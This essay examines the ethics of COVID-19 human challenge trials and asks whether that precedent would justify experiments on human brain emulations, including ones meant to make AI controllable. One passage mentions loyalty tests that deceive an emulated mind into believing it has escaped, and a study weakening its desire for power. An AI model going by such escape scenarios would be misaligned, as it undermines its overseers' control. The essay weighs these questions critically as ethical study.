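Ethicists who specialise in these studies disagreed on whether the stakes justified the trials. In May 2020, *Ethics of controlled human infection to address COVID-19* (Shah, Miller and colleagues) noted that most of the debate had assumed the trials had high social value. The paper's 22 authors agreed on the conditions a trial should meet, but not on whether its value was enough to justify the risks at that time. They thought further evidence or discussion could resolve the disagreement.

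### Would the benefit reach people?

The philosopher Nicholas Evans argued that supporters of the trials were counting a benefit that might never arrive. In *Human Infection Challenge Studies* (Evans, 2020), he wrote that "vaccines are not vaccinations" and held that social value requires some confidence that a vaccine will reach people at scale in the world as it is, not just that it could.

In July 2020 Evans had several reasons for doubt. Britain and the United States had claimed priority for their own populations, and the US government was leaving the World Health Organization. US law lets the government license a publicly funded invention to other manufacturers, but no agency had used that power in 40 years. In one poll, a third of Americans said they would not try to get vaccinated. Evans wanted governments to commit money and agree on how to share a vaccine before anyone infected a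 volunteer, but he did not conclude that the trials were wrong in principle.

Evans also cited a precedent from December 2016, when a group of experts considered a challenge study of the Zika virus and advised against it for the time being. The epidemic was not a sufficient reason by itself, and nobody had shown that the study would speed up a vaccine or that ordinary field trials would be too difficult.

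Evans's condition is right, but failing to meet it only reduces the expected benefit. If a third of people refuse a vaccine, the other two-thirds can still gain from having it sooner. If rich countries take the first doses, an earlier vaccine still saves lives there, although the benefit is less fairly shared. His objection is stronger against the hope, common among volunteers, that the trials would help everyone everywhere. Funders could have worked toward that by testing cheap vaccines that need no freezer, but neither the US nor the UK programme showed much interest in doing so.

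### What happened instead

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $18 billion on vaccines. It picked a handful of candidates and paid companies to manufacture them before anyone knew whether they worked. Supporters of challenge trials had hoped that the trials would guide both the choice of candidates and the decision to manufacture them.

Pfizer and Moderna began their large field trials on 27 July. In November both reported that their vaccines prevented more than 90 percent of illness, and US regulators authorised them in December, less than five months after the trials began. This was much faster than Berry and colleagues had predicted even for an adaptive trial. The virus was spreading so widely that cases accumulated quickly, the vaccines were nearly twice as effective as the hypothetical one in their analysis, and regulators granted emergency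 authorisation without the usual long review.

By May 2020, Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, had asked for a plan for a British challenge study. The study infected its first volunteers about ten months later, in March 2021. The government announced £33.6 million for the work on 20 October 2020, and the first volunteer entered the study 137 days after that. Even this shorter period is longer than the longest set-up time in Berry and colleagues' model, and the team was still working out what dose of virus to use.

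Suppose challenge trial researchers had started on the day Eyal and colleagues published their proposal and had been ready by 27 July, 118 days later. With Berry and colleagues' timings, they would have known whether a vaccine worked by about 6 October, roughly a month before Pfizer and Moderna did, but they would still have lacked most of the safety data. At best, then, the trials could perhaps have saved a few weeks. In practice, they saved no time on the first vaccines.

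Supporters reply that the world was lucky. The vaccines worked better than anyone had expected, and field trials were quick partly because governments had failed to control the virus. If lockdowns had succeeded, researchers might have waited many months for enough cases, and many experts who disliked the idea of challenge trials accepted that they could become necessary then. Johnson & Johnson, whose vaccine was behind its rivals, paid for a challenge virus in case that happened. It stopped this work when its field trial recruited 45,000 people without major delay, and US regulators authorised its vaccine in February 2021.

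This is a good argument for having prepared sooner, but a weaker one for infecting people, because most of the preparation, such as manufacturing the virus and reserving hospital rooms, puts no volunteer at risk. Only finding the right dose requires exposing anyone. A government could therefore have done nearly all of the preparation in 2020 and then checked how the field trials were going before infecting volunteers. The US National Institutes of Health did roughly this, although without much enthusiasm, and its virus was not ready until after the first vaccines were.

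### Was the UK study worth doing anyway?

By March 2021 regulators had already authorised several vaccines, so the British team could no longer hope to deliver the first one. Williams and colleagues list the study's remaining purposes: testing later vaccines and drugs, studying how the virus spreads, finding an immune response that predicts protection, and measuring how long immunity lasts. A challenge trial can also compare vaccines made by different companies, which companies rarely pay to do because one company's vaccine will come out worse.

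Francis Collins and Seema Shah were among the critics who doubted that the knowledge would be worth the risk. John Moore, a microbiologist, called the project "a race for money and glory". He had some grounds for suspicion, because the head of hVIVO's parent company had told shareholders it was lucky that a Belgian competitor didn't want the risk of "messing around with Covid". A company with that attitude is a poor judge of a study's value to society, but its motives do not show that the study lacked value.

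The study produced useful knowledge, most importantly about the day-by-day course of an infection from the moment of exposure and how well rapid tests detect it. Millions of people in Britain were using those tests in 2021, so even modestly better advice on when to take them could have prevented many infections, though nobody seems to have estimated how many.

Chiu and Hampshire (2025), two of the investigators, defended the study in *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'* after critics questioned its ethics in a medical journal. They wrote that the study had made an important contribution to knowledge of the disease and to preparation for later pandemics, and that follow-up of at least a year had found no long-term harm that noticeably affected the volunteers. The word "noticeably" excludes the lower scores on the cognitive tests, but some volunteers did notice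 lasting trouble with smell.

How much value did the study need? With each volunteer's estimated risk of death capped at one in 250,000, the expected number of deaths among the 36 was at most:

36 ÷ 250,000 ≈ 0.00014

A team could run about 7,000 such studies before expecting one death. The chance that any of the 36 volunteers would need hospital treatment was below 1 percent. The findings about infection and testing were probably enough to justify those risks, even if the study did not speed up any vaccine.

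The lasting effects make the case for the study less clear-cut. It is still reasonable to think the study was worthwhile, particularly since its volunteers knew that lasting effects were possible. But researchers justify influenza challenge trials in the same way, by citing a small risk, willing adults and useful knowledge. The pandemic made the knowledge useful to more people. The prospect of saving thousands or millions of lives, which had made the proposal famous, was no longer part of the justification.

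### Did the emergency relax the rules?

WHO's working group on COVID-19 challenge studies required a study to meet every one of its eight criteria. The group set them out in *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues):

| Criterion | Compared with ordinary research on healthy people |
|---|---|
| Strong scientific justification | The same, plus a stated place in the wider research effort |
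| Benefits that can reasonably be expected to outweigh the risks | The same, with estimates of time gained and lives saved |
| Consultation with the public and experts | Stricter, because it begins before the study and continues after it |
| Coordination between researchers, funders, policy-makers and regulators | Stricter, with public registration and rapid sharing of data |
| A suitable site | Stricter, since only experienced centres may run the first studies |
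| Selection of participants to limit risk | The same or stricter, starting with healthy adults aged about 18 to 30 |
| Review by a specialised independent committee | Stricter, because it adds to the usual local review |
| Rigorous informed consent | Stricter, with tests of understanding and repeated consent |

Nothing in the list gives up a protection for speed. Jamrozik and colleagues wanted committees to work quickly without becoming less stringent. On their view, the pandemic was a reason for more care, because researchers should follow "especially high standards" when risks or uncertainty are high, or when public trust is particularly important, as in an emergency.

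The treatment requirement is the clearest candidate for a relaxed rule. *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies* describes earlier challenge studies as limited to mild diseases and those that a rescue therapy could reliably stop. Early guidelines from Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences allowed a challenge study only if the risk of harm was "minimal". Jamrozik and colleagues did not require a cure and accepted that volunteers might face more risk and uncertainty than in many established challenge studies.

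They did not appeal to the emergency to defend either point, though. On treatment, they gave the supporters' usual reply that researchers already ran challenge studies of diseases with no specific cure. On risk, they insisted that it stay within "acceptable upper limits" but gave no figure, which leaves an ethics committee a good deal of discretion. The text was evidently a compromise, since one of the group's members, Charles Weijer, argued strongly elsewhere that the trials needed a cure.

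Two conditions on risk are easy to run together here. Let r be the net risk to a volunteer, V the study's expected social value, f(V) the greatest risk that this much value could justify, and c the upper limit on risk. Then a study is acceptable only if:

r ≤ f(V) and r ≤ c

A pandemic increases V, and therefore f(V). A study that would be too risky for a slightly better cold remedy may be acceptable for a coronavirus vaccine. This applies the ordinary rule to a more valuable study. The emergency relaxes the rules only if it also raises c or lets researchers proceed without consent.

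*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* reports that many people in the debate thought the limit on risk depended on the benefit. But the proposals suggest that they were shaped in part by a limit that did not simply rise with the benefit. If the virus had killed one in ten infected young adults, Berry and colleagues' trial would have killed about 25 of its 250 volunteers and might still have saved 8,000 lives. If only the total number of lives mattered, that trial would be easy to defend, but none of the leading proposals came close to defending it.

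The exclusion of older people is more telling, because it was a real choice. A challenge trial in volunteers over 70 would have been far more dangerous, but also far more informative, because it would have shown whether the vaccine protected those most likely to die. Eyal and colleagues set the maximum age at 45, Berry and colleagues at 25, and WHO's group suggested about 30 for the first studies. Jamrozik and colleagues would consider older volunteers only after studies in the young had gone well, and only if no safer study could answer the question. All of them gave up some social value to keep the risk down, even during the emergency.

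### Later criteria for emergencies

In 2025 WHO published a new version of its criteria, for public health emergencies in general. *Standard Operating Procedures*, part of a coronavirus vaccine research plan from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises the new version as seven criteria instead of eight. WHO merged public consultation with the coordination of research, and kept scientific justification, the weighing of benefits against risks, site selection, low-risk participants, independent review and consent.

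The wording has changed slightly since 2020. Reviewers then had to form a specialised committee, but now they must be "appropriately qualified", so a standing committee with the right expertise might be enough. Consent must be "ongoing", which the 2020 group also wanted. Neither change lets researchers impose more risk when an emergency is worse.

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, also distributes WHO's *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*. PAHO's introduction calls for the "highest ethical standards" and says the guidance is urgent because somebody will probably propose such studies in the next emergency. As an example of their value, it cites what the COVID-19 studies taught about infection and the accuracy of diagnostic tests, but it does not claim that they sped up a vaccine.

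### Research exceptionalism

The best-known case against relaxing standards is *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, which the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman published in *Science* in May 2020. It argues against research exceptionalism, the view that an emergency justifies loosening the ordinary rules of research. London and Kimmelman had in mind the rush of small, badly designed studies of COVID-19 treatments. Many researchers were testing the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine at the same time and competing for the same patients, often without a proper comparison group.

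London and Kimmelman mainly argue that the rules make research useful. Doctors in an emergency need to know which treatments work. A weak study can't show this, can mislead them, and uses up patients and staff that a better study needed. London and Kimmelman therefore wanted pandemic research to meet the usual standards: an important question, a rigorous design, honest analysis, full and prompt reporting, and a realistic chance of completion.

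London and Kimmelman's argument refutes any appeal to the stakes as an excuse for poor science, since poor science does not deliver the benefit. It applies less to well-designed challenge trials, because an experiment can be excellent science and still be dangerous, and critics of these trials mostly objected to the danger. Showing that an emergency does not raise the limit on risk requires a further argument about what researchers owe the people they study, and London and Kimmelman were mainly concerned with the quality of evidence. Kimmelman also co-wrote the *Science* paper by Shah and colleagues, which left open the possibility that COVID-19 challenge trials were acceptable.

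Chappell and Singer, who counted the deaths that delay would cause, held nearly the opposite view of caution in an emergency. They applied their principle of risk parity beyond challenge trials, arguing that researchers could skip animal tests of promising treatments if informed volunteers accepted the danger. Eyal and colleagues also considered relaxing the requirement for animal testing, and pointed out that Moderna's first vaccine trial was already going ahead without the tests that would normally come first.

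Under risk parity, the limit on risk also changes with circumstances. If society accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk for nurses, volunteers may run a comparable risk. If a worse pandemic led society to accept one in twenty for nurses, researchers could offer volunteers roughly the same risk. Chappell and Singer would see this as consistent. But a society under pressure may accept terrible risks for its nurses because it has no alternative, whereas researchers can usually run a field trial instead.

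This disagreement made no practical difference in 2020 and 2021. The risk of death in the UK study was about 80 times lower than that of donating a kidney, so it was below any limit either side was likely to propose.

### Averting a disaster or improving life

Hans Jonas's 1969 essay *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects*, one of the founding works of research ethics, defends the idea that emergencies are morally special. Jonas, a philosopher, distinguished research that averts a disaster from research that improves life. He thought that averting a disaster carries more weight, and that an extraordinary danger can excuse extraordinary measures.

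In his view, most medical research aims at improvement. Steady deaths from cancer or heart disease are a misfortune for the people who die and their families, but society survives them. Progress against these diseases is therefore optional, and nobody wrongs future patients by pursuing it more slowly. If researchers mistreated people to go faster, society would lose something it needs more than the cure. An uncontrolled epidemic is different, because society cannot let it continue.

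COVID-19 seems to fit Jonas's idea of a disaster, at least as scientists saw it in March 2020, but the distinction is not entirely clear. Eyal and colleagues cited a projection of 20 million deaths, which was about a quarter of one percent of the world's population, and cancer kills roughly ten million people every year. COVID-19 may not have qualified if a disaster must threaten society's survival. But if a high death toll is enough, cancer should qualify too, and the exception would cover much of medicine.

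Even if one accepts the distinction, the danger justifies an experiment only if the experiment is a means of averting it. A challenge trial that brought the first vaccine forward by months might have done that. The study that began in London in March 2021, when vaccines were already in use, was mostly research for improvement, with some immediate use in fighting the ongoing epidemic. By Jonas's reasoning, it had to meet the ordinary conditions, and it largely did.

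Jonas also allowed that a society may act to prevent a disaster that has not yet begun, but he thought such cases justify less drastic measures than a present danger because they are less urgent. A forecast AI catastrophe would be one such case.

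## Which conditions of the trial could a study on emulations meet?

Experiments on emulations could resemble the UK study closely or hardly at all, so a fair test of the precedent starts with one that resembles it closely. Suppose a woman has agreed to a brain scan, and a laboratory now runs a person emulation made from it. The emulation works well, remembers her life, talks sensibly and knows that it is a copy. Researchers want to know whether they can change one motive in a human-like mind without disturbing the rest. They hope the answer will help developers build AI systems that stay under human control. They propose to weaken the copy's desire for power, observe it for a day and then reverse the change. The copy reads the plan, asks questions and agrees, on the understanding that it may stop at any time.

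The researchers would first have to decide whether an emulation deserves the protection given to a human volunteer. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggested assuming that an emulation could have the same mental processes as whatever it copies. His reason, given in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, is that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer. It is safer to give an emulated mouse virtual painkillers than to bet that it feels nothing. He thought the same caution should apply to human emulations, whose suffering would be as bad as anyone else's. If he is right, the study has to meet the conditions that protected the London volunteers.

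| Condition | UK study, 2021 | Bounded study on a willing emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Forms sent early, talks with staff | Met, if the emulation works well |
| Close monitoring | Staff on watch day and night | Met, and probably in more detail |
| Agreement by the person at risk | Each volunteer agreed for himself or herself | Possible by design, if researchers ask the copy itself |
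| Independent review | Specialised committee | Possible by design, though the law might not require it |
| Freedom to refuse and leave | Free to go home until exposure, then quarantine | Partly possible by design, otherwise doubtful |
| Repair of harm | Rescue therapy, but no cure for lost smell | Possible for lasting changes, not for suffering already felt |
| Known limit on risk | Estimated from infections in ordinary life | Doubtful for most changes to a mind |
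| Social value | Modest but fairly direct | Doubtful |

### Who has to agree?

The original could sign a consent form before the scan, and her consent would carry some weight. The copy would start with her values and memories, including the memory of signing. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them, one respondent argued that a faithful emulation of someone keen to survive by emulation would by definition still be keen. By the same reasoning, the copy of an eager research volunteer should be eager too.

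The person being scanned decides before anyone knows what life as an emulation is like. If she expects to survive the scan while the copy bears the harm, she has less reason to be careful than Jacob Hopkins, a challenge trial volunteer who had to weigh the danger of long COVID to himself.

Whether the original can consent for the copy seems to depend on whether they are the same person, which philosophers dispute. If they are different people, she cannot volunteer the copy, just as she could not volunteer her sister. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes that identity carries over, even to several emulations of one brain, but allows that other views are plausible. On that assumption the copy has already consented, but it can still change its mind, as the London volunteers could until the drops went into their noses. So on either view researchers have to ask the copy once it is running, and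 they do not need to settle the dispute about identity first. They also need the original's permission, because the scan is of her brain and the copy will have her private memories.

Some emulations might not be based on a single person. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company building an emulation called Emma by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Although the volunteers all gladly agreed to be scanned, none of them could consent on Emma's behalf.

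Nobody can ask a copy whether it wants to exist before running it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation starts life dependent on others without having agreed to it, whereas an airline passenger chooses to depend on the pilot. Bradley and Saad think that Emma's makers wrong her by creating her for their own purposes when they can foresee the harm they will do to her. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by recruiting emulations that already exist for their own reasons, such as people who chose emulation to outlive their bodies. The UK team likewise recruited people who already had lives to go back to. But the first emulations could not be recruited this way, because researchers would have made them to study them.

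### Does one copy's agreement cover another?

A team could start ten copies of an emulation from the same saved state, change five and leave five alone. This would give a better comparison than the London trial did, since its infected and uninfected volunteers probably differed biologically from the start. The ten copies would still be a sample of one person, so the result might not hold for anybody else.

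Sandberg raised a similar problem with Live Science, asking whether a contract binds both copies if one party to it is copied. He left the question open. In research, it seems clearer that each copy must consent for itself. At the moment of copying, all ten would probably give the same answer to the same request, so one copy's answer would be a good prediction of the others'. But a surgeon who wants to operate on a man cannot rely on the consent of his identical twin, however alike they are. If the emulation agreed before the team copied it, each of the ten remembers agreeing and may still withdraw.

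One copy's refusal should count for more than its agreement. If one of ten nearly identical minds refuses, the other nine agreements seem less certain, and a careful team would stop to find out why it refused.

The team could also abuse the saved state. Suppose that, because of small random differences between runs, the copy agrees in only 5 percent of conversations. If the team restores the saved state after every refusal and asks again, the chance of getting at least one yes in 100 attempts is:

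1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The final conversation would look like valid consent, and the copy would not remember refusing. Bradley and Saad imagine something similar in Emma's case, where her makers test which state of mind suits each task and find that she does much of her office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. A team could search in the same way for the mood in which a copy is most willing to volunteer. To prevent this, the researchers would have to ask the copy only once, when it is in a state they did not choose in order to get its consent, and give an outside body a complete log of every run.

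### Can the copy really say no?

Consent means little if refusing is dangerous. Sandberg, in a passage that Chomanski quotes, writes that an emulation's data and mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". The emulation may not control the hardware it runs on, and somebody could copy it without its knowledge.

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something that it needs to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. B is less vulnerable if the need is less important, if several independent people could meet it, or if rules limit A's freedom to withhold what B needs.

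The London volunteers depended on staff for food and medical care while they were in sealed rooms, but the staff had no right to withhold either. The volunteers also had phones and families, and they went home within about three weeks. An emulation in a laboratory would depend on the researchers for electricity, processing time and everything it saw and heard. Chomanski compares its position to a very small child's, except that the emulation has an adult mind and may never grow out of its dependence.

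Chomanski uses a thought experiment to judge whether creating such a being could be acceptable. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The child will carry a device that lets Balthasar, the man receiving the offer, change its personality, mood and intelligence, or kill it, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, he thinks the answer depends largely on what would stop Balthasar from abusing the device. So for the copy's consent to be free, something outside the laboratory has to limit what the researchers can do, even if their intentions are good.

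Sandberg suggested giving emulations strict privacy, legal protection or ownership of their hardware, and perhaps encryption or tamper-resistant computers. Chomanski replies that the people enforcing these rules would be no more trustworthy than the researchers. He also doubts ethics committees, because there is little solid evidence on how well they protect research subjects. He prefers competition. Emulations could earn money and pay rival companies to protect them, switching if the service was poor, or they could choose which country to be citizens of.

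His doubts about ethics committees also apply to the one that approved the UK study. But the London volunteers had other protections, because they could complain to a newspaper, consult a lawyer or go home. Competition would help an emulation with an income, but a copy that a laboratory had started last week would have no money. The research funder could solve part of this problem by paying an independent host in advance to run the copy. The researchers would then have to send their proposed changes to the host, and the copy could contact its own adviser without going through the researchers.

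An independent host would also make it clearer what happens to a copy that withdraws. If the laboratory switched off copies that withdrew, a copy would have a powerful reason to continue. The host would therefore have to promise to keep the copy running at a reasonable speed whether or not it took part. This promise resembles Imperial College London's offer of specialist care and insurance to later challenge volunteers, but it could last much longer. Sandberg noted that researchers might also have a lasting duty to care for emulations that turned out to be damaged.

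Even after moving to a new host, an emulation could not be sure what the laboratory had kept. A London volunteer who went home left some blood samples behind, but an emulation might leave a complete duplicate of itself, which the researchers could run without telling anyone. Encryption might make this harder, but the emulation would have to trust whoever set it up, and the original scan would still exist.

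The experiment could also affect the copy's ability to withdraw. A coronavirus infection might make a volunteer tired and miserable, but he can still decide to quit. If researchers change what the copy wants, the change itself may make it willing to continue. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, whose makers shaped her to be happy in her work, so she would probably say that she was. Researchers could partly remedy this by setting a time limit before the change, reversing the change when the time is up whatever the copy then says, and asking again whether it wants to continue. They could also leave alone the abilities that the copy uses to make decisions. That would protect its consent, but it would exclude many of the studies that matter most for AI, because they test whether altered motives stay altered.

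Another problem is that many tests of an AI system's loyalty may work only if the subject doesn't know it is being tested. Emma's makers, for example, repeatedly trick her into thinking she has escaped. The London team could tell volunteers everything it knew about the procedure without spoiling the study. The power study could probably do the same if it measured ordinary behaviour, but it could not honestly offer full information and then stage a false escape.

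### What would limit the harm?

The UK team could rely on records of ordinary infections, but no such record would exist for a change to an emulated mind. The researchers would have to learn about its dangers from the experiments themselves, and that takes a great many subjects. If they make the same change n times and see no serious harm, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks greater than about:

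3 ÷ n

Researchers would need about 9,000 trials without harm to rule out a risk above one in 3,000, which is a kidney donor's risk of death, and about 750,000 to reach the UK study's limit of one in 250,000. Copying an emulation makes those numbers possible in principle, but every copy would be another subject facing an unmeasured risk.

There is also some reason to expect harm. Carl Shulman, quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, wrote that researchers could alter emulations to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and that the experiments would probably leave many of them cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Even if he is too pessimistic, the early supporters of COVID-19 trials never had to defend an experiment that was likely to cause serious injury.

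Some changes would be much better understood. If the team reproduced the effect of a mild sedative that millions of people have taken, it could estimate the risk from their experience, much as the London team used data on ordinary infections. This would be the most defensible first study. Errors in the emulation would still be a danger, because a drug that is harmless to a brain might affect a slightly faulty model of one differently. Tests on animal emulations could catch some errors, but testing an emulated mouse would reveal little about changes to a person's ambitions, and if Sandberg's principle is right, the mouse might suffer too.

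Researchers would also have to limit how long the study lasted for the emulation, which might differ greatly from the time that passed in the laboratory. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma goes through about ten million years of experience in just under two years. If a single emulation ran at that speed, each minute in the laboratory would last more than nine years for the emulation, so a doctor who took a minute to respond to its distress would be far too late. The London safety board could pause between groups of volunteers and look at the results. A team would have to run an emulation at ordinary human speed to give it comparable protection.

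Ethics committees might also have no authority over the study. Chomanski quotes the philosopher John Basl, who noted in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness had no oversight like that for human or animal research. The UK study was not legally a clinical trial, but its researchers still had to satisfy an ethics committee. If the law treated an emulation as a computer file, a team might not need anyone's approval. A funder could still insist on a review if it could find reviewers who understood both research ethics and emulations.

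### What can a backup undo?

The team could save an emulation's complete state just before the experiment and restore it afterwards. No challenge volunteer had this safeguard, so researchers could not undo a London volunteer's lasting loss of smell by returning them to their state before exposure.

The team could undo a change by restoring only the parts it altered, but the copy would then keep its memories of the day and any distress that came with them. Restoring the whole backup would remove both the memories and any unexpected damage. Sandberg told Live Science that an emulation might risk its life, die and start again without the memories since the last backup. He thought death was usually bad partly because it permanently stops someone's experience and identity, so this "partial death" might be less bad. That assumes the restored copy is the same individual who took part. If it isn't,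 the participant has ceased to exist and somebody else has taken its place, which a volunteer who agreed to lose a day's memories might not have agreed to.

Even on the more hopeful view, restoring an emulation from a backup does not undo its suffering. Suppose a hospital operated on a patient without anaesthetic and then gave him a drug that erased his memory of the operation. The drug would spare him nightmares, but he would still have been in agony for an hour. An experiment can harm its subject both while it runs and afterwards, and a backup affects only the lasting harm.

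Restoring a backup could also make the harm easier to repeat. Running a painful test n times from the same state causes n times the suffering, but the copy remembers none of it and agrees each time thinking this is its first test. Unlike a London volunteer, who could describe his infection to others and complain in public about the trial, a restored copy could not warn the next volunteer or decide that once was enough. To make up for this, the team would need to set a limit on repetitions beforehand, tell the copy about every earlier run before asking again, and let an outsider read the records. With these precautions, a backup would be a better remedy for lasting damage than anything the London team had, but it would not justify inflicting more pain.

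Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral practices rest on assumptions about humans that need not hold for digital minds. The rules on consent, for example, assume that a volunteer remembers what happened to her and cannot be returned to the state she was in before she agreed.

### From an experiment to an averted catastrophe

In 2020 health authorities counted COVID-19 deaths every day, and when the UK study began, regulators had already authorised several vaccines. The researchers knew what the disease did, how a vaccine could help and who would use the results. The case for an emulation experiment depends on a much longer chain of events, and nobody has observed any of them.

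The first condition is that the result arrives while the danger is still ahead. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is possible at all, while the LessWrong author discussed earlier expects AI to match people well before then. Bradley and Saad set Emma's story in 2080, and to allow time for emulation they imagine that governments ban larger AI models for decades after a series of disasters. Without such a pause, the AI systems that the experiment was supposed to make safe might arrive before its first subject.

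The experiment must then produce a true and useful finding. The finding also has to hold for the dangerous systems, which may have little in common with a human brain. Their developers must use it, and using it must prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The following calculation is purely illustrative. Each probability is invented and assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

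| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The result arrives in time | 0.2 |
| The experiment produces a true and useful finding | 0.1 |
| The finding also holds for the dangerous AI systems | 0.05 |
| Their developers use it | 0.3 |
| Using it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened | 0.01 |

The chance that all five steps succeed is:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.000003

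That is three in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected benefit is:

0.000003 × 8,000,000,000 = 24,000 lives

The American vaccine trial that statisticians modelled in 2020 had an expected benefit of 80 lives, using a pessimistic estimate of its chances of success. So the emulation experiment looks 300 times as valuable, even though it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

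This is the best argument from the stakes, and it has some merit. People reasonably pay to guard against unlikely disasters, and a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. It makes no sense to demand a daily count of deaths for such a danger, because by the time anyone could count them it would be too late.

But the 24,000 figure is much less reliable than the 80. If each of the five invented probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from about 100 lives to nearly six million. Statisticians in 2020 could check their assumptions about infection rates and recruitment against events, and within months they knew which were wrong. Nobody could check the figures for the emulation experiment this way, so a researcher who wanted the study to go ahead could choose figures that favored it.

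The experiment might also make a catastrophe more likely. A method for changing what a mind wants would help a government that wanted obedient soldiers as well as a developer that wanted safe AI. Emma's makers eventually prepare special editions of her for armies and totalitarian regimes. Someone might also steal an emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought open development would make the technology safer if computers could be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they could not. In the illustration, a three in a million chance of causing a catastrophe would cancel the experiment's whole expected benefit.

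Researchers would also have to show that they could not learn the same thing more safely. Often they could, by experimenting on the AI systems that cause the concern. They would then not need the doubtful inference from human minds to artificial ones. Researchers already study how to edit what language models remember and believe. This objection to emulation studies is weaker if those AI systems can also suffer, as Bradley and Saad think their near-term successors might. But if a sedative study on an emulation would mainly improve knowledge of sedatives, its social value is that of ordinary medical research, and its supporters should defend it on that basis.

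Ordinary benefits may be enough to justify the mildest studies, as they probably were for the London trial. A gentle, well-understood and reversible change to an emulation that freely agreed would need little justification. Researchers would need to appeal to the catastrophe only when the proposed harm is too great for ordinary benefits to justify. In the COVID-19 trials, the upper limit on risk applied at that point, and the number of lives at stake did not raise it.

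## Would the precedent cover experiments without consent?

A faulty emulation might be too confused to consent to an experiment, and a healthy one might understand the request and refuse. Researchers who feared an AI catastrophe might want to go ahead anyway, and they could claim the pandemic had already established that a great emergency justifies putting people at risk.

### What consent did in the 2020 arguments

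In Eyal and colleagues' view, the expected benefit was a reason to ask people to volunteer, but it did not justify infecting anyone who refused.

Eyal and colleagues applied the same idea to bystanders. In some earlier studies, participants could infect sexual partners or fetuses, who had not consented. Eyal and colleagues' design would prevent this by isolating the volunteers, which they counted as an advantage. If they had thought that a projected 20 million deaths could override anyone's objection, they would have had little reason to mention a small risk to a few bystanders.

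Chappell and Singer put more weight on the stakes. In a Washington Post article, which Chappell excerpted in *Op-ed on Pandemic Ethics* (2020), they wrote that research ethics normally aims above all to prevent exploitation, but that in a pandemic "the overriding aim must be to avoid a potentially catastrophic toll". They wanted to loosen other restrictions but keep informed consent, although that sentence, read alone, could justify almost anything. In their academic paper, they denied suggesting "any weakening" of informed consent. They thought a consent requirement would have been enough to prevent the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

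Chappell and Singer's principle of risk parity compares volunteers with workers, many of whom had no real choice about the risks they ran. The principle doesn't imply that if a government may push a bus driver into a dangerous job during a pandemic, it may also push him into a dangerous experiment. Chappell and Singer treated the coercion of workers as an additional moral harm of the pandemic, which willing volunteers could help to shorten. Forcing people into experiments would add to that harm.

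A year later, Chappell went further in *'Risky Research' Redux* (2021), a blog post written before a 1Day Sooner panel on the upper limit of risk, and denied that any absolute limit exists. He argued that if volunteers give informed consent, the social value of the research need only outweigh the risk. He found this straightforward because beneficence (promoting the overall good) and autonomy (respecting people's choices about their own lives) both support it, but he added that conflicts between the two "can be morally tricky".

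An experiment on an unwilling subject is such a conflict. Chappell's position also makes consent more important than it was for Eyal and colleagues, who also accepted an upper limit on risk. Without that limit, consent is the only remaining protection that does not weaken as the stakes grow. If researchers dropped the consent requirement too, a large enough expected benefit would justify any harm to anyone.

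### The argument for going further

The case for extending the precedent starts with the pandemic's stakes, which did raise the level of risk that a study's value could justify. Consent matters too, but governments override it when enough is at stake. They quarantine infectious people and conscript soldiers, and in 2020 they confined healthy people to their homes. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including the subject of the experiment. So if the prospect of saving thousands or millions of lives can justify risk to volunteers, the prospect of saving billions might justify risk to subjects who have not consented.

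Many people who take rights seriously would accept part of this. They think that a right can give way when respecting it would allow a sufficiently terrible disaster. Call the expected benefit B, and let T be the threshold that it must exceed before researchers may override a refusal. They may then experiment on an unwilling subject only if:

B > T

The dispute is about how high T is, and whether any benefit could reach it. The COVID-19 trials don't help settle this, because the volunteers waived the right in question, so the trials were equally permissible whether T is a thousand lives, a billion lives or infinite. This is why philosophers who deny that numbers alone can outweigh a wrong to one person could sign 1Day Sooner's open letter alongside Singer, who is a utilitarian.

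Suppose a taxi driver offers to take an injured stranger to hospital for free. The injury is a reason to make the offer and to accept it. If a driver refused, a passer-by might still be right to take the taxi without permission, but another driver's offer wouldn't show that.

In the UK study, hundreds of the people the team phoned had lost interest, and a few more withdrew during screening. The team let them go and recruited others. Because tens of thousands of people had registered, the researchers never had to ask whether the stakes could justify infecting someone who refused.

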